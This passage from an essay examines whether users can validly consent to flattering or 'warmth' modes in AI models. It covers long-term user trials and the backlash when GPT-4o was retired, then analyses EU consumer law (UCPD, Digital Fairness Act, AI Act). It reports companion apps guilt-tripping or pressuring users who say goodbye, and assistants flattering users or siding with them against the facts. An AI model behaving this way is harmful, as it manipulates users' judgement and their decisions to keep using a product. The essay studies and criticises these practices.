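The result depends on whose scores count. In the table, the last column applies four of the possible rules to a flattering mode.

| Whose scores the AI tries to raise | What it does to Bob | What the rule implies for a flattering mode |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Converts him, because his later approval outweighs his first objection | Flattery pays if users grow to like it |
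| Bob's at the end | Converts him, because his objection no longer counts at all | A survey of long-term users settles the matter |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone, but if he had started as a conspiracy theorist, would keep him one | The choice made in January holds for good |
| Those of every possible Bob, each of whom must be at least as satisfied as if the AI did nothing | Leaves him alone | The user must favour the mode both before and after its influence |

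Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find a flaw in each. Some reward influence that people would not want, and others are so cautious that the AI often does nothing. The last rule in the table is appealing as a limit on a flattering mode, but it might also forbid the running coach, because the user at six in the morning would rather have silence.

Asking people again doesn't necessarily help either. Carroll and colleagues point out that someone whose preferences have become "locked-in" may ask to stay as they are. Their examples are invented, so they show that this can happen but not how often. Researchers have to follow users over time to measure that.

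### When wanting outlasts liking

The closest trial to a test of a warmth slider comes from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted one model's internal activity to build five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, professed feelings and claimed to have experiences of its own. In the trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to a randomly assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

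Kirk and colleagues measured how much people liked the AI separately from how much they wanted it. At the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had narrowed to 4 points, partly because the relationship-seeking versions had lost some of their appeal and partly because people had come to like the cold ones more. Yet people with the relationship-seeking versions reported an average of 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and their interest in future AI companionship was also about 6 points higher at the end of the month.

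Overall, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The friendly versions led to roughly one additional case for every 23 people who used them instead of the cold ones, and one for every 11 among people who also discussed personal topics. Using the friendly AI for a month had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

Someone in that 23% would probably renew a "more warmth" setting. A provider that measured satisfaction by renewals would count that person as satisfied, even though they were enjoying the assistant less than before and were apparently no better off.

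The trial mainly measured reported sadness and intentions, and "wanting" is a strong word for these. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. Kirk and colleagues also offered participants extra time to say goodbye to their AI, and 44% took it, but the friendly versions as a group did not get significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones. In the largest group, 45%, liking and wanting the AI rose together, as they do with most things people enjoy.

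The effects were strongest at a moderate level of friendliness, and the most effusive version put people off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that level. If this holds for commercial products, a "Maximum warmth" setting may be less worrying than the pleasant one just above the default.

### What other long trials found

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) varied whether an AI agreed with users but kept its tone constant. For three weeks, most of their 1,364 American participants discussed personal dilemmas with an AI that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them, while a fourth group had no AI. Participants generally preferred to take such problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point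 scale among those who used the affirming AI than among those who used the neutral one. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70).

These differences are small. Compared with the neutral group, people with the affirming AI spent about as much time with others, felt about as well understood by them, and were no less humble about their own opinions. The AI's style made no difference to their emotional well-being. The shift in where people go for advice still matters for consent, because friends and family are the most likely to tell users they have become harder to talk to since turning the mode on.

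The same researchers let 500 other people briefly try all three styles without labels, and 54.6% picked the affirming one. They mostly said it understood them best, and were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that offering a choice of styles is unlikely to protect users. But the result also supports the case for allowing a flattering mode, because these people wanted the affirming AI without having spent months with it.

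The two trials' results conflict on one point. Participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial felt better understood by the AI as the weeks passed, whereas those in Kirk and colleagues' trial felt less understood. The trials used different models and questions, and nobody can yet say which pattern users of a commercial assistant should expect.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a trial by researchers from MIT and OpenAI, is often cited as evidence of dependence. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. In March 2025, they reported that people using the voices were less lonely and less dependent than people using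 text, but not if they used the voices heavily. Their revised abstract reports no significant effects of either the voices or the topics.

The remaining finding is a correlation. People who chose to use the chatbot more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and saw less of other people. Heavy use may have caused this, or people who were having a bad month may have turned to the chatbot more. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all made people better or worse off.

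Other studies point in various directions:

- Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, had 183 people either talk to Replika or play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. Replika had no significant overall effect on their social lives, but people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it affected their relationships with family and friends more.
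- *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) followed people for a week and found that those who sent a companion more messages had a larger drop in loneliness, the reverse of the pattern among heavy ChatGPT users.
- *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users about a year apart and linked sustained companionship to lower well-being. Only 439 of the original 1,182 answered the second survey, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots altogether.
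- *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) comes nearest to the running coach. Over six weeks, an exercise-coaching chatbot with added empathy did not produce significantly different weekly changes from one without it, though 18 participants dropped out.

Together, these results give a provider reason to doubt that continued use shows continued approval, though they don't support the claim that chatbots generally capture their users. A direct test would have to let people choose a persuasion setting, use it for a while and then decide whether to renew it, and none of the trials did this.

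### When the user says goodbye

Consent that someone can withdraw at any time is easier to defend than consent that binds them, but it becomes harder to defend if the AI influences whether they withdraw. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user in 200 short conversations with each of six apps and say at the end of each conversation that it was leaving.

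Five of the apps answered users' goodbyes with guilt, pressure or a tempting hint in 37.4% of cases on average, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some characters said the user was leaving too soon, and others wrote as if they were physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs for mental wellness, never did this, so companion apps can evidently let users leave without these tactics.

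De Freitas and colleagues then tested such replies on 1,161 people, who chatted with an AI for 15 minutes before sending a goodbye. After a polite farewell from the AI, people stayed for an average of 16 more seconds and sent 0.2 messages. When the AI wrote that it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Curiosity and anger explained the extra engagement across the tactics, but enjoyment did not. Three-quarters of the people who kept writing after a manipulative reply repeated that they wanted to leave.

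In a further experiment, people recognised the "one more thing" reply as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye but were no more inclined to give up the app. A provider that waited for complaints or cancellations would miss the manipulation.

People in these experiments were trying to end one conversation, not turn off a setting for good, and most of them left within a couple of minutes. But someone who wants a companion to stop being so affectionate has to ask it while it is still affectionate, and its reply could easily work in the same way.

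### The loss of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. Users protested under the tag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers, then retired it in early 2026. This is the largest example outside an experiment of people losing an AI whose manner they had grown used to.

Some of the protest sounds like dependence. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who described GPT-4o as a friend and "cried all morning". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests reading the protest as grief at a broken attachment rather than a considered judgement that the new model was worse. On this reading, GPT-4o's warmth produced the demand for more of it, so the users' pleas are no better evidence of consent than the vampires' recommendations.

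The other reading is that people liked a product and objected when a company took it away without notice. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts and found signs of personal attachment in 402 (27%). Other users complained that they had spent months building their work around the model's habits, or that the replacement was less creative. Many wanted to choose for themselves, including one who wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classed about one in ten of roughly 57,000 posts as mainly about users' rights and AI governance.

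The protest fits both readings, so it can't show which is right. A dependent user and a discerning one would each ask for the model back, and one person may be both. The people who posted were also not a random sample of those who lost the model, and nobody had recorded what they wanted from an assistant before they used GPT-4o. GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in ability as well as warmth. The grief is ambiguous too, because people also grieve the loss of good things.

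Resolving the doubt by assuming dependence would be unfair, because if wanting to keep something proved that it had impaired a person's judgement, nobody could validly consent to anything they came to love. OpenAI also could not have cited the protest as proof that users had consented to GPT-4o's manner, which had been the default.

### What continuing consent would need

If a persuasion setting can affect a user's decision to renew it, a single permission can't justify it indefinitely. The user needs an easy way to turn it off, an expiry date for the permission, and a chance to renew it while the influence is off.

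Exit is easy only if the user can turn the mode off in one or two steps, without persuading the assistant. The user should do this on an ordinary settings screen, so that a flattering or affectionate character can't reply to the request. The user should also keep their past conversations, because losing them would be a penalty for leaving. This won't be enough for everyone. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) reports that deleting the app worked for some people trying to quit chatbots, while others found it difficult or went back.

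A running coach on a phone only nags, and the user can always ignore it. An easy exit seems to conflict with self-binding like that of Ulysses, who would have drowned if he could have untied himself. A user who wants the coach to be harder to quit could choose in advance to have any cancellation take effect the next day. The coach should still stop at once if the user reports an injury or distress, because the user did not have these in mind when making the plan.

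If the permission expires, a flattering mode stops unless the user renews it, rather than continuing through inertia like the preselected options that people rarely change. The running plan has a natural end, such as the date of a race, but "always take my side" has none, so the provider would have to pick one. Kirk and colleagues saw liking and wanting diverge within four weeks, which makes a month a sensible first guess, though nobody has tested it. The permission should also lapse when the provider changes the model enough to alter what the setting does.

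Frequent renewal requests are tiresome, as cookie banners are, and the provider learns nothing from users who renew by reflex. Providers could reasonably ask often about a mode that misleads people about their own work, and rarely or never about mild warmth. People who have grown attached to a character also need notice before it changes, or the expiry could repeat the shock of losing GPT-4o.

The hardest condition to meet is that users renew their consent while the influence is off. Some evidence suggests that time away changes how people see their use of AI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the one-day group. Two weeks after the break ended,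 they were still less lonely and reported a greater sense of autonomy. They also said they were using AI less, although the logs some of them shared showed no significant difference.

That was a break from AI altogether, and the participants were people willing to take one for $40 a week. Someone whose assistant merely stopped flattering them might notice much less. The break would also have to be long enough, because a person asked on the first day without a companion may be missing it the most. Similarly, sadness in Kirk and colleagues' trial rose when people were about to lose access. And "off" can't mean the default if the default is itself agreeable.

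A provider could switch the mode off for two weeks, replace it with a version it has tested for even-handedness, and only then ask whether the user wants the mode back. It could also show the user a few of their earlier questions, with the answers they got in the flattering mode next to the answers they would have got without it. Suppose the assistant praised a business plan in March, but without the mode would have pointed out that the plan had no customers. A user who sees both answers can judge much better whether they want the mode back.

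Even then, the user's judgement may not return to what it was in January, and some of the changes may be improvements. A user who still wants the mode after a real break has given much stronger evidence of consent than one who never turned it off. If most users decline to turn it back on, the provider should stop citing their earlier satisfaction as a defence.

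## How EU unfair-practices law judges a chosen setting

The strength of a company's evidence that a user consented to flattery does not determine whether the company broke consumer law in how it sold the setting. In the EU, the main test comes from the *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), or UCPD, which prohibits unfair treatment of consumers in almost every line of business. Each member state has turned the directive into national law, which national authorities and courts enforce. The Court of Justice in Luxembourg decides what the directive means.

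The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), or DFA, would replace the UCPD with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The proposal keeps the substance of the UCPD's general test, its rules on misleading and aggressive practices, and its blacklist. An analysis of a persuasion setting under the present law would therefore mostly still apply if the European Parliament and the member states adopted the DFA.

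### Which practices the law covers

The UCPD covers any "commercial practice", meaning anything a trader does, communicates or leaves out that is "directly connected with the promotion, sale or supply" of a product to consumers. The European Union later amended the definition of a product to mention digital services and digital content, so an AI assistant is a product. The definition does not require the user to pay for it.

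A settings screen, the label on a flattering mode and an offer to upgrade all fit this description easily. The assistant's answers are a harder case because they are the product itself. The directive's preamble limits the law to practices directly related to influencing decisions about products, and a provider could argue that telling a user her sister is greedy is unrelated to selling anything. That argument is weaker if the company has tuned the answers to keep people subscribed, because the flattery then also helps retain customers, and the law applies after a sale as well as before it.

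The user must also be acting outside their trade or profession. Someone who writes novels as a hobby and shows the assistant a chapter is a consumer. Someone who asks it about the business they run may not be one, so the UCPD might not protect the user who received false praise for a business plan.

### The general test

Under Article 5(2), a commercial practice is unfair if it is contrary to "professional diligence" and materially distorts, or is likely to materially distort, the average consumer's economic behaviour.

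Professional diligence is the skill and care that people may reasonably expect from a trader, judged by honest market practice or good faith. This standard is hard to apply to a flattering mode because companies have hardly begun to sell such modes, so there is no settled practice for comparison. A regulator might point out that OpenAI withdrew an update in April 2025 because it flattered people too much. The provider could fairly reply that its users, unlike OpenAI's, had asked for flattery.

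Article 2(e) defines material distortion as using a practice to "appreciably impair" someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. A regulator therefore has to connect the practice to a decision. If a user understood less than they should have about a setting but would have subscribed anyway, the company has not distorted their behaviour in this sense.

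The decision must also be a "transactional decision", which Article 2(k) of the UCPD defines as a decision about whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or dispose of a product, or to exercise a contractual right over it. The Court of Justice has read this definition broadly. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), a case about a supermarket's advertisement for discounted laptops, it held that the decision to enter the shop was a transactional decision because it was directly related to a possible purchase.

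The European Commission went further in its 2021 guidance on the directive, which treats continuing to use a service, for instance by scrolling through a feed, as a transactional decision. Article 3(3) of the DFA would write this into law. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito et al., 2026) describes the article as a clarification that consolidates the existing interpretation of the UCPD. The article would still make a difference, because courts must follow a regulation but not Commission guidance.

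Flattery seems most likely to affect the decision to keep using an AI. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants were more inclined to return to an AI that had sided with them. If returning is a transactional decision, a regulator does not have to show that a compliment led someone to buy an upgrade.

Many of the decisions that matter most to users still fall outside the definition. Sending a weak chapter to forty literary agents or refusing to speak to a sister is not a decision about the assistant. The UCPD protects consumers' economic interests, so it can apply to the flattery behind such choices only if the flattery also affects how people buy, keep or use the product.

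### Misleading labels and missing warnings

The general test is a fallback. Article 5(4) specifically classes misleading and aggressive practices as unfair, so a regulator who proves either does not also have to prove a breach of professional diligence.

Under Article 6, a trader misleads by giving false information, or by deceiving the average consumer through the "overall presentation" even if every statement is correct. The deception must concern one of the listed subjects, which include the product's benefits, risks, fitness for purpose and expected results, and the trader's motives. It must also be likely to cause the consumer to take a transactional decision that they would not otherwise have taken.

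This list covers a setting's label much more clearly than the assistant's praise. "This mode gives you honest feedback" would be a false statement about the product if the mode was built to exaggerate. If the assistant falsely says "Your chapter is ready for agents", the statement is about the chapter, though a regulator could argue, less directly, that it also misleads people about how good the assistant is as an adviser. The list applies more directly if the assistant recommends a paid editing service that the user does not need, because it includes the need for a service.

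A trader breaches Article 7 by leaving out "material information" that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, or by giving it in an unclear, ambiguous or untimely way. The trader must also make its commercial intent clear where the context does not. A court must allow for limits of space, so it would not expect a small slider to carry a long explanation, but it could consider whether the company explained the setting elsewhere.

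According to the law firm Wiggin's (2022) summary of the Commission's 2021 guidance, a dark pattern can break the directive even if the company did not intend to mislead anyone, and "ambiguous language" is one example. If a company called its flattering mode "Supportive" simply because the word tested well, its good intentions would not be a defence.

Under Article 12, a court or authority can require a trader to prove its factual claims, and can treat a claim as inaccurate if the proof is inadequate. If a provider advertised its default setting as even-handed, an authority could ask for test results to support that claim. The power covers only claims the trader has made, so a vague label gives an authority less to ask about than a precise one.

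### Pressure and undue influence

A practice is aggressive under Article 8 if it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence and is likely to significantly impair the average consumer's freedom of choice. Under Article 2(j), a trader exerts undue influence by using its power over a consumer to apply pressure, even without force or threats, in a way that leaves them much less able to make an informed decision.

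Flattery doesn't fit this definition well. A provider may have power over a user who has confided in its assistant for months, but praise is not pressure in the ordinary sense, and people rarely feel that a compliment restricts their freedom. The farewell messages that De Freitas and colleagues studied fit better. A companion that makes someone feel guilty for leaving does apply pressure, and a user who decides to stay is deciding to continue using the service.

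Under Article 9, a court must consider, among other things, how persistent the practice is, whether there are onerous barriers to cancelling or switching, and whether the trader exploited a misfortune it knew about that was grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. Suppose a user tells the assistant that his wife has died, and the assistant then uses his grief to sell him a more expensive companion. The provider could not defend this by showing that the user had chosen a warm tone in the settings.

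### The blacklist

Annex I lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so an authority doesn't have to prove any effect on consumers. The original list had 31 entries, none of which mentions flattery or agreement. The EU has since added others.

A few entries describe practices close to what an assistant might do. Point 11 prohibits paid promotion in editorial content unless the trader makes the payment clear. This matters for an assistant that recommends partner products, although a court would have to decide whether a chatbot's answer is "editorial content in the media". Point 7 prohibits false claims that an offer is about to end. Point 22 prohibits traders from creating the false impression that they are not acting as traders, and a companion character that begs its user to upgrade "for us" may come close to that.

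### The average consumer and Compass Banca

Courts apply most of these tests to an imaginary average consumer, who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect", allowing for social, cultural and linguistic factors. According to the directive's preamble, this is not a statistical test, so a judge may decide how this consumer would typically react without commissioning a survey. A practice that misleads only people more credulous than the average consumer is usually lawful, unless the special rule for vulnerable groups in Article 5(3) applies.

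In the experiments on defaults and flattery, people are considerably less careful than that. In *Compass Banca* (2024), an Italian court asked the Court of Justice whether the law should take account of such findings. According to *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca* (Hinrichs and De Hert, 2025), when customers came to sign for a loan, the bank also presented them with an optional insurance contract covering risks unrelated to the loan. The Italian competition authority found that this presentation made the two look like a single offer, an example of what psychologists call framing. It also noted that people who need a loan often need it quickly. The authority had wanted the bank to leave seven days between the two signatures. When the bank offered other commitments instead, the authority fined it €4.7 million for an aggressive practice.

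The Court of Justice kept the average consumer as its standard but held that cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in thinking, may impair this person's judgement. Somebody who is only "reasonably" observant can overlook things or give too much weight to whatever a company emphasises. Earlier cases had accepted this for particular products, such as food with misleading pictures on the packaging, but according to Hinrichs and De Hert, the Court had not previously recognised biases in such general terms.

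The Court also held that a regulator cannot rely on the risk of a bias alone. The regulator must have "duly established" that, in the particular circumstances, the practice affects the average consumer enough to materially distort their behaviour. According to IPPT's summary of the judgment, *CJEU* (2025), offering a loan and unrelated insurance together is not always aggressive. The offer does not amount to pressure merely because it is likely to create a framing bias.

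A regulator would therefore need evidence about the provider's own screen to condemn a preselected flattering mode. The average effect that Jachimowicz and colleagues found for defaults would not be enough. If the provider had framed flattery as "support" and candour as "harshness", the regulator would probably do better to argue that those words were misleading than to call the mode aggressive, because the framing alone would not make it aggressive.

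In the same judgment, the Court allowed national authorities to order a cooling-off period once they have established that a practice is unfair, unless an equally effective measure would interfere less with the business. By the same reasoning, an authority that found a flattering mode unfair might require a pause, with the flattery switched off, before the user renews it, but it could not require every company to impose such a pause as a precaution.

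Hinrichs and De Hert call the judgment a "very cautious adaptation". They think the threshold for proving unfairness is rather high and expect courts in different countries to apply it differently. Poznański, in *The bounded rationality of the average consumer*, partly approves of the Court's reasoning and partly criticises it, and thinks it leaves room for courts to treat the average consumer as having some human limitations.

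### What the user's opt-in changes

No article of the UCPD makes consent a defence to an unfair practice. The idea appears only in two Annex I prohibitions, one on "persistent and unwanted solicitations" by phone, email or similar means, and one on demands for payment for products the consumer has not "solicited". If the consumer requested the contact or the product, the company has not committed the prohibited act. The European Union also specified in 2005 that a consumer's failure to reply after receiving unsolicited goods is not consent.

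In *Wind Tre* (2018), the Court of Justice considered when a customer has requested a service. Two Italian phone companies had sold SIM cards with internet and voicemail already switched on, and charged buyers who used these services or did not turn them off. The Court held that a customer requests a service only by making a free choice, which requires clear and adequate information. Although buyers had chosen the card, the services were therefore unsolicited if the companies had not disclosed them and their cost. A user who selects "Friendly" and gets an assistant that sides with them in quarrels has also asked for one thing and received something extra, though the assistant does not usually charge for it.

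*Compass Banca* supports the same conclusion. The customers had signed for the insurance and could have refused it, but neither the Italian authority nor the Court treated their signatures as decisive. The Court focused on how the bank's presentation affected customers' ability to decide.

The opt-in still matters as evidence. If users chose a flattering mode after reading an accurate description, it is hard to argue that the company deceived them about it. Someone who asked a running coach to nag them has not been harassed when it does. The opt-in may also weaken the claim that the practice changed the user's decision, because a user who knowingly chose flattery would probably have subscribed anyway. And a company that obtained a clear request can more plausibly claim that it acted in good faith.

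The law judges a setting by its likely effect on the average consumer more than by its effect on any one user. A user who studies sycophancy might understand a vague label perfectly, and her consent would be real by Faden and Beauchamp's standard, but the label could still be unlawful if it would mislead the average consumer. If an inattentive user misses a warning that most people would have read, his consent is doubtful, but the company may have done all that the law requires.

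The UCPD also does not affect the rules on contract validity, so a subscription can be binding even though the company used an unfair practice to sell it. An authority can order the company to stop the practice without proving that anyone lost money or that the company was negligent. In this respect the law is more like the rules on food labelling than those on patient consent, because a food inspector does not have to ask whether each shopper objected.

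### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act gives consent a more visible role but prohibits much less. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and the resulting decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm". Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they distort behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm.

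The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, issued in February 2025, call for a narrow reading of these bans, partly because they carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Mild flattery that encourages someone to keep an unnecessary subscription would rarely do the significant harm that the bans require, but the UCPD requires no harm of that size.

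The AI Act is broader than the UCPD in the harm it covers, which can be physical, psychological or financial and can fall on "another person". The UCPD protects consumers in their dealings with traders, so it does not cover a sister who suffers because an assistant encouraged her brother's suspicions. The AI Act could in principle cover her, but an authority would have to show a manipulative technique and serious harm, and one family quarrel may not be enough.

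The guidelines distinguish manipulation from "lawful persuasion", which works openly, gives accurate information and respects people's ability to choose. They add that consent plays an important role in some cases, such as a system that uses subliminal techniques to help people learn a foreign language faster. The Commission would not consider this system manipulative if it operates transparently and users make a free and informed choice to use it. The comparison is very helpful to providers, since the learner's agreement makes a technique that works outside awareness acceptable.

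But the same guidelines say that the ban also covers people who know about an attempt to influence them and still cannot resist it. The two passages are compatible only if consent requires more than awareness. The guidelines describe an informed decision as one that includes understanding how the system might affect one's own behaviour. A user who knows that a mode flatters but wrongly believes the flattery will not mislead them may not meet that standard. The language learner also wants the technique's effect, which is knowing more words, while hardly anyone turns on a flattering mode to acquire false beliefs about their novel.

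Under Recital 29, part of the Act's preamble, the bans should not affect lawful medical treatment, such as psychological therapy or physical rehabilitation, when practitioners follow the applicable law and medical standards, for example by obtaining the patient's explicit consent. This consent operates within a profession that has its own standards and supervision, so the recital would not help a therapist who used a patient's signature to justify bad therapy. A provider might cite the recital to show that the Act allows people to agree to being influenced, but a general-purpose assistant has no comparable standards for flattery.

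The recital also provides that ordinary commercial practices that comply with the law are not in themselves harmful manipulation. Under the guidelines, compliance with other laws is a sign that a practice is lawful persuasion, but avoiding the AI Act's bans does not excuse a company from consumer law. A provider who wants to rely on the AI Act's tolerance for persuasion must therefore still pass the UCPD test.

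For most assistants, the UCPD is more important than the AI Act. Goodwin (2025), a law firm, notes that the AI Act generally imposes only minimal obligations on consumer chatbots. *Addictive design as an unfair commercial practice* similarly finds the AI Act less useful than the UCPD against designs that hold people's attention, though still somewhat relevant.

### "Always take my side" under two labels

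Suppose a company includes the "always take my side" mode in a paid subscription, and users have to turn it on themselves. Two versions of the app use the same model and give the same answers, but they label the mode differently. One label reads, "Takes your side even when you may be wrong, and can leave out facts that favour other people. You may not notice when it does this." The other reads, "Supportive: warm and encouraging."

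| Step in the UCPD test | Honest label | Vague label |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial practice | Yes | Yes |
| Misleading action (Article 6) | Unlikely, if the mode behaves as described | Possible, if people take the label to mean only a change of tone |
| Misleading omission (Article 7) | Unlikely, if users see the label before they choose | The strongest argument, because the label leaves out the risk of one-sided advice |
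| Aggressive practice (Articles 8 and 9) | Not without pressure, such as a barrier to turning it off | The same |
| Professional diligence and distortion (Article 5(2)) | Arguable, if warned users still cannot judge the mode | Arguable, but hardly needed if the label is misleading |
| Blacklist (Annex I) | No obvious entry | No obvious entry |

The vague label is probably unlawful if the provider knows that the mode withholds the other side of a dispute and this affects what people buy or keep using. People choosing an adviser would want to know that it will not be impartial. Most people use "supportive" to describe a friend who listens, and a friend can listen without hiding inconvenient facts. This weakens the provider's best defence, which is that any adult can guess what the label means.

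The authority would still have to connect the label with a transactional decision. Turning on a mode inside an app is not clearly such a decision, so it would be safer to look at subscriptions. In an invented example, the company shows each label to 1,000 new customers chosen at random, and 400 subscribe after seeing the vague label and 300 after seeing the honest one. Leaving chance aside, at least 100 of the 400 would not have subscribed had they seen the honest label. A result like this would be good evidence of distortion. If the two groups subscribed and stayed at the same rates, the authority would have a much weaker case, even if many of those who saw the vague label had misunderstood the mode.

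With the honest label, the company has told users what it is selling, so a claim of deception would probably fail. An authority could still argue under the general test that months of flattery leave even a warned customer unable to judge whether the subscription is worth keeping. Fogg and Nass's experiment lends this some support, because participants responded to flattery they knew was unearned. *Compass Banca* allows a court to consider such weaknesses in judgment, but the experiment is too small and old to establish anything about a modern assistant. On present evidence, the honestly labelled mode is likely to be lawful for ordinary adult users.

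The mode would become unlawful in some circumstances. Its label becomes false if the company updates the model and the mode begins to invent facts instead of leaving them out. The assistant may also use its position to sell. If it took the user's side against a partner who thought the subscription to the assistant was a waste of money, it would directly influence a decision about the product, and a label about quarrels in general might not prepare the user for that.

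### Whether the law reaches too far or not far enough

Critics can argue that the law is too broad if it treats a decision to keep chatting as a transactional decision. Nearly everything a company does to improve a service makes people use it more, so good jokes and fast answers would influence transactional decisions too, and companies may not know which ways of pleasing users are allowed. "Professional diligence" gives them little guidance about a product this new. A cautious company might drop its flattering mode, even for adults who understood it and wanted it.

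The directive addresses this because a practice must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and the preamble accepts marketing that influences behaviour without doing so. Making an assistant funny does not make its users less able to judge it. Cases are harder when the feature users enjoy also impairs their judgement, and the objection about uncertainty has some force there.

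*The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* (Goutbeek, 2025) reports that Apple, Google, TikTok and others told the Commission that EU law already addresses the harms the DFA is meant to tackle. Companies have not generally argued that the existing law is too broad, and a company that says the law already covers these harms cannot easily claim that a misleading settings menu is outside the UCPD. The digital rights group EFF takes a middle position. Its *Digital Fairness in the EU* supports an explicit ban on misleading interfaces but opposes rules that dictate how companies must design their products. Under that approach, the law could require an accurate label on "always take my side" without deciding whether the mode may exist.

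The argument that the law is too weak is mainly about proof. According to the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, which summarise the case law on this point, an authority need only show that a practice is likely to affect the average consumer's decision, not that it changed a particular customer's decision. But since *Compass Banca*, an authority that bases its case on cognitive biases has to support that likelihood with evidence about the specific situation. The best evidence would be an experiment like the one with two labels, which only the company can easily run. Outsiders can test a chatbot's answers, but they cannot see which customers renewed or which screen persuaded them.

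In *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025), BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, asks for changes that would address much of this. It wants lawmakers to adjust the burden of proof for consumers, redefine the average consumer to reflect everyone's potential vulnerability online, and make fairness by design part of professional diligence. It also wants the UCPD to apply to unfair practices regardless of the type of harm, which could bring some of the psychological effects of flattery within the law. *Addictive design*, by contrast, argues that designs built to hold people's attention are already unfair under the existing text, at the very least under the general test.

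The DFA would satisfy only part of this list. It would strengthen enforcement, in addition to its separate rules on manipulative interfaces. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the Commission could investigate certain widespread infringements itself and impose fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. Larger fines would give companies more reason to keep records of how people understand their settings, but would not themselves provide the evidence an authority lacks about a particular menu.

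The slow pace of legal proceedings is a further difficulty. The Italian authority fined Compass Banca in November 2019, and the Court of Justice answered the Italian court's questions in November 2024. An insurance form may look much the same after five years, but OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default warmth, renamed its personalities and added a warmth control within one year. A court working at that pace would be judging a setting that no longer existed.

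## Who counts as a vulnerable consumer

An honestly labelled flattering mode is probably lawful if a court judges it by its effect on the average consumer. But the people it harms most may be very different from that consumer. Article 5(3) of the UCPD sometimes requires courts to consider the effect on a vulnerable group instead, and the European Commission has proposed changing who can belong to such a group.

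### What Article 5(3) requires

The rule applies when a practice is likely to distort the economic behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group. Its members must be particularly vulnerable to the practice or the product because of "their mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", and a reasonable trader would have to foresee that vulnerability. The court then judges the practice from the perspective of the group's average member.

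Infirmity and age are fairly easy to apply. A person in a manic phase has a mental infirmity even if the phase passes in a month, and age can make both the young and the old vulnerable. Credulity is a readiness to believe things, whatever the reason, and is much vaguer. Loneliness and grief aren't on the list in Article 5(3). In the directive's preamble, the words "such as" come before the same causes, which suggests they are only examples, and the Commission's 2021 guidance extends the concept to vulnerabilities that depend on context. But courts don't have to follow the guidance, so a healthy adult who is merely lonely can't count on Article 5(3) for protection.

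People widowed in the past year are easier to identify as a group than people who feel low this evening. The trader doesn't need to know which of its customers belong to the group. Article 5(3) covers practices that are likely to distort the decisions of only a vulnerable group. If a flattering mode distorts nearly everyone's decisions, an authority can judge it by its effect on the average consumer and doesn't need Article 5(3).

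Not knowing that its customers are vulnerable does not always excuse a trader, because the test is what the trader should have foreseen. A company that advertises an AI companion as a cure for loneliness should foresee that lonely people will subscribe. The case is less clear for a general assistant. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI found that heavier users of ChatGPT ended up lonelier, so OpenAI can foresee that some of its heavy users are lonely. But it has less reason to foresee that these users are unusually susceptible to flattery, which an authority would have to show.

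The law considers the average member of a group, not the most fragile one. If the average widower would understand a warning, the company hasn't broken the law merely because one widower was too distraught to take it in.

Under Article 5(2), when a company directs a practice at a particular group, a court judges the practice by its effect on the average member of that group, and nobody has to prove infirmity or credulity. An app advertised to widowers would therefore be judged by its effect on the average widower.

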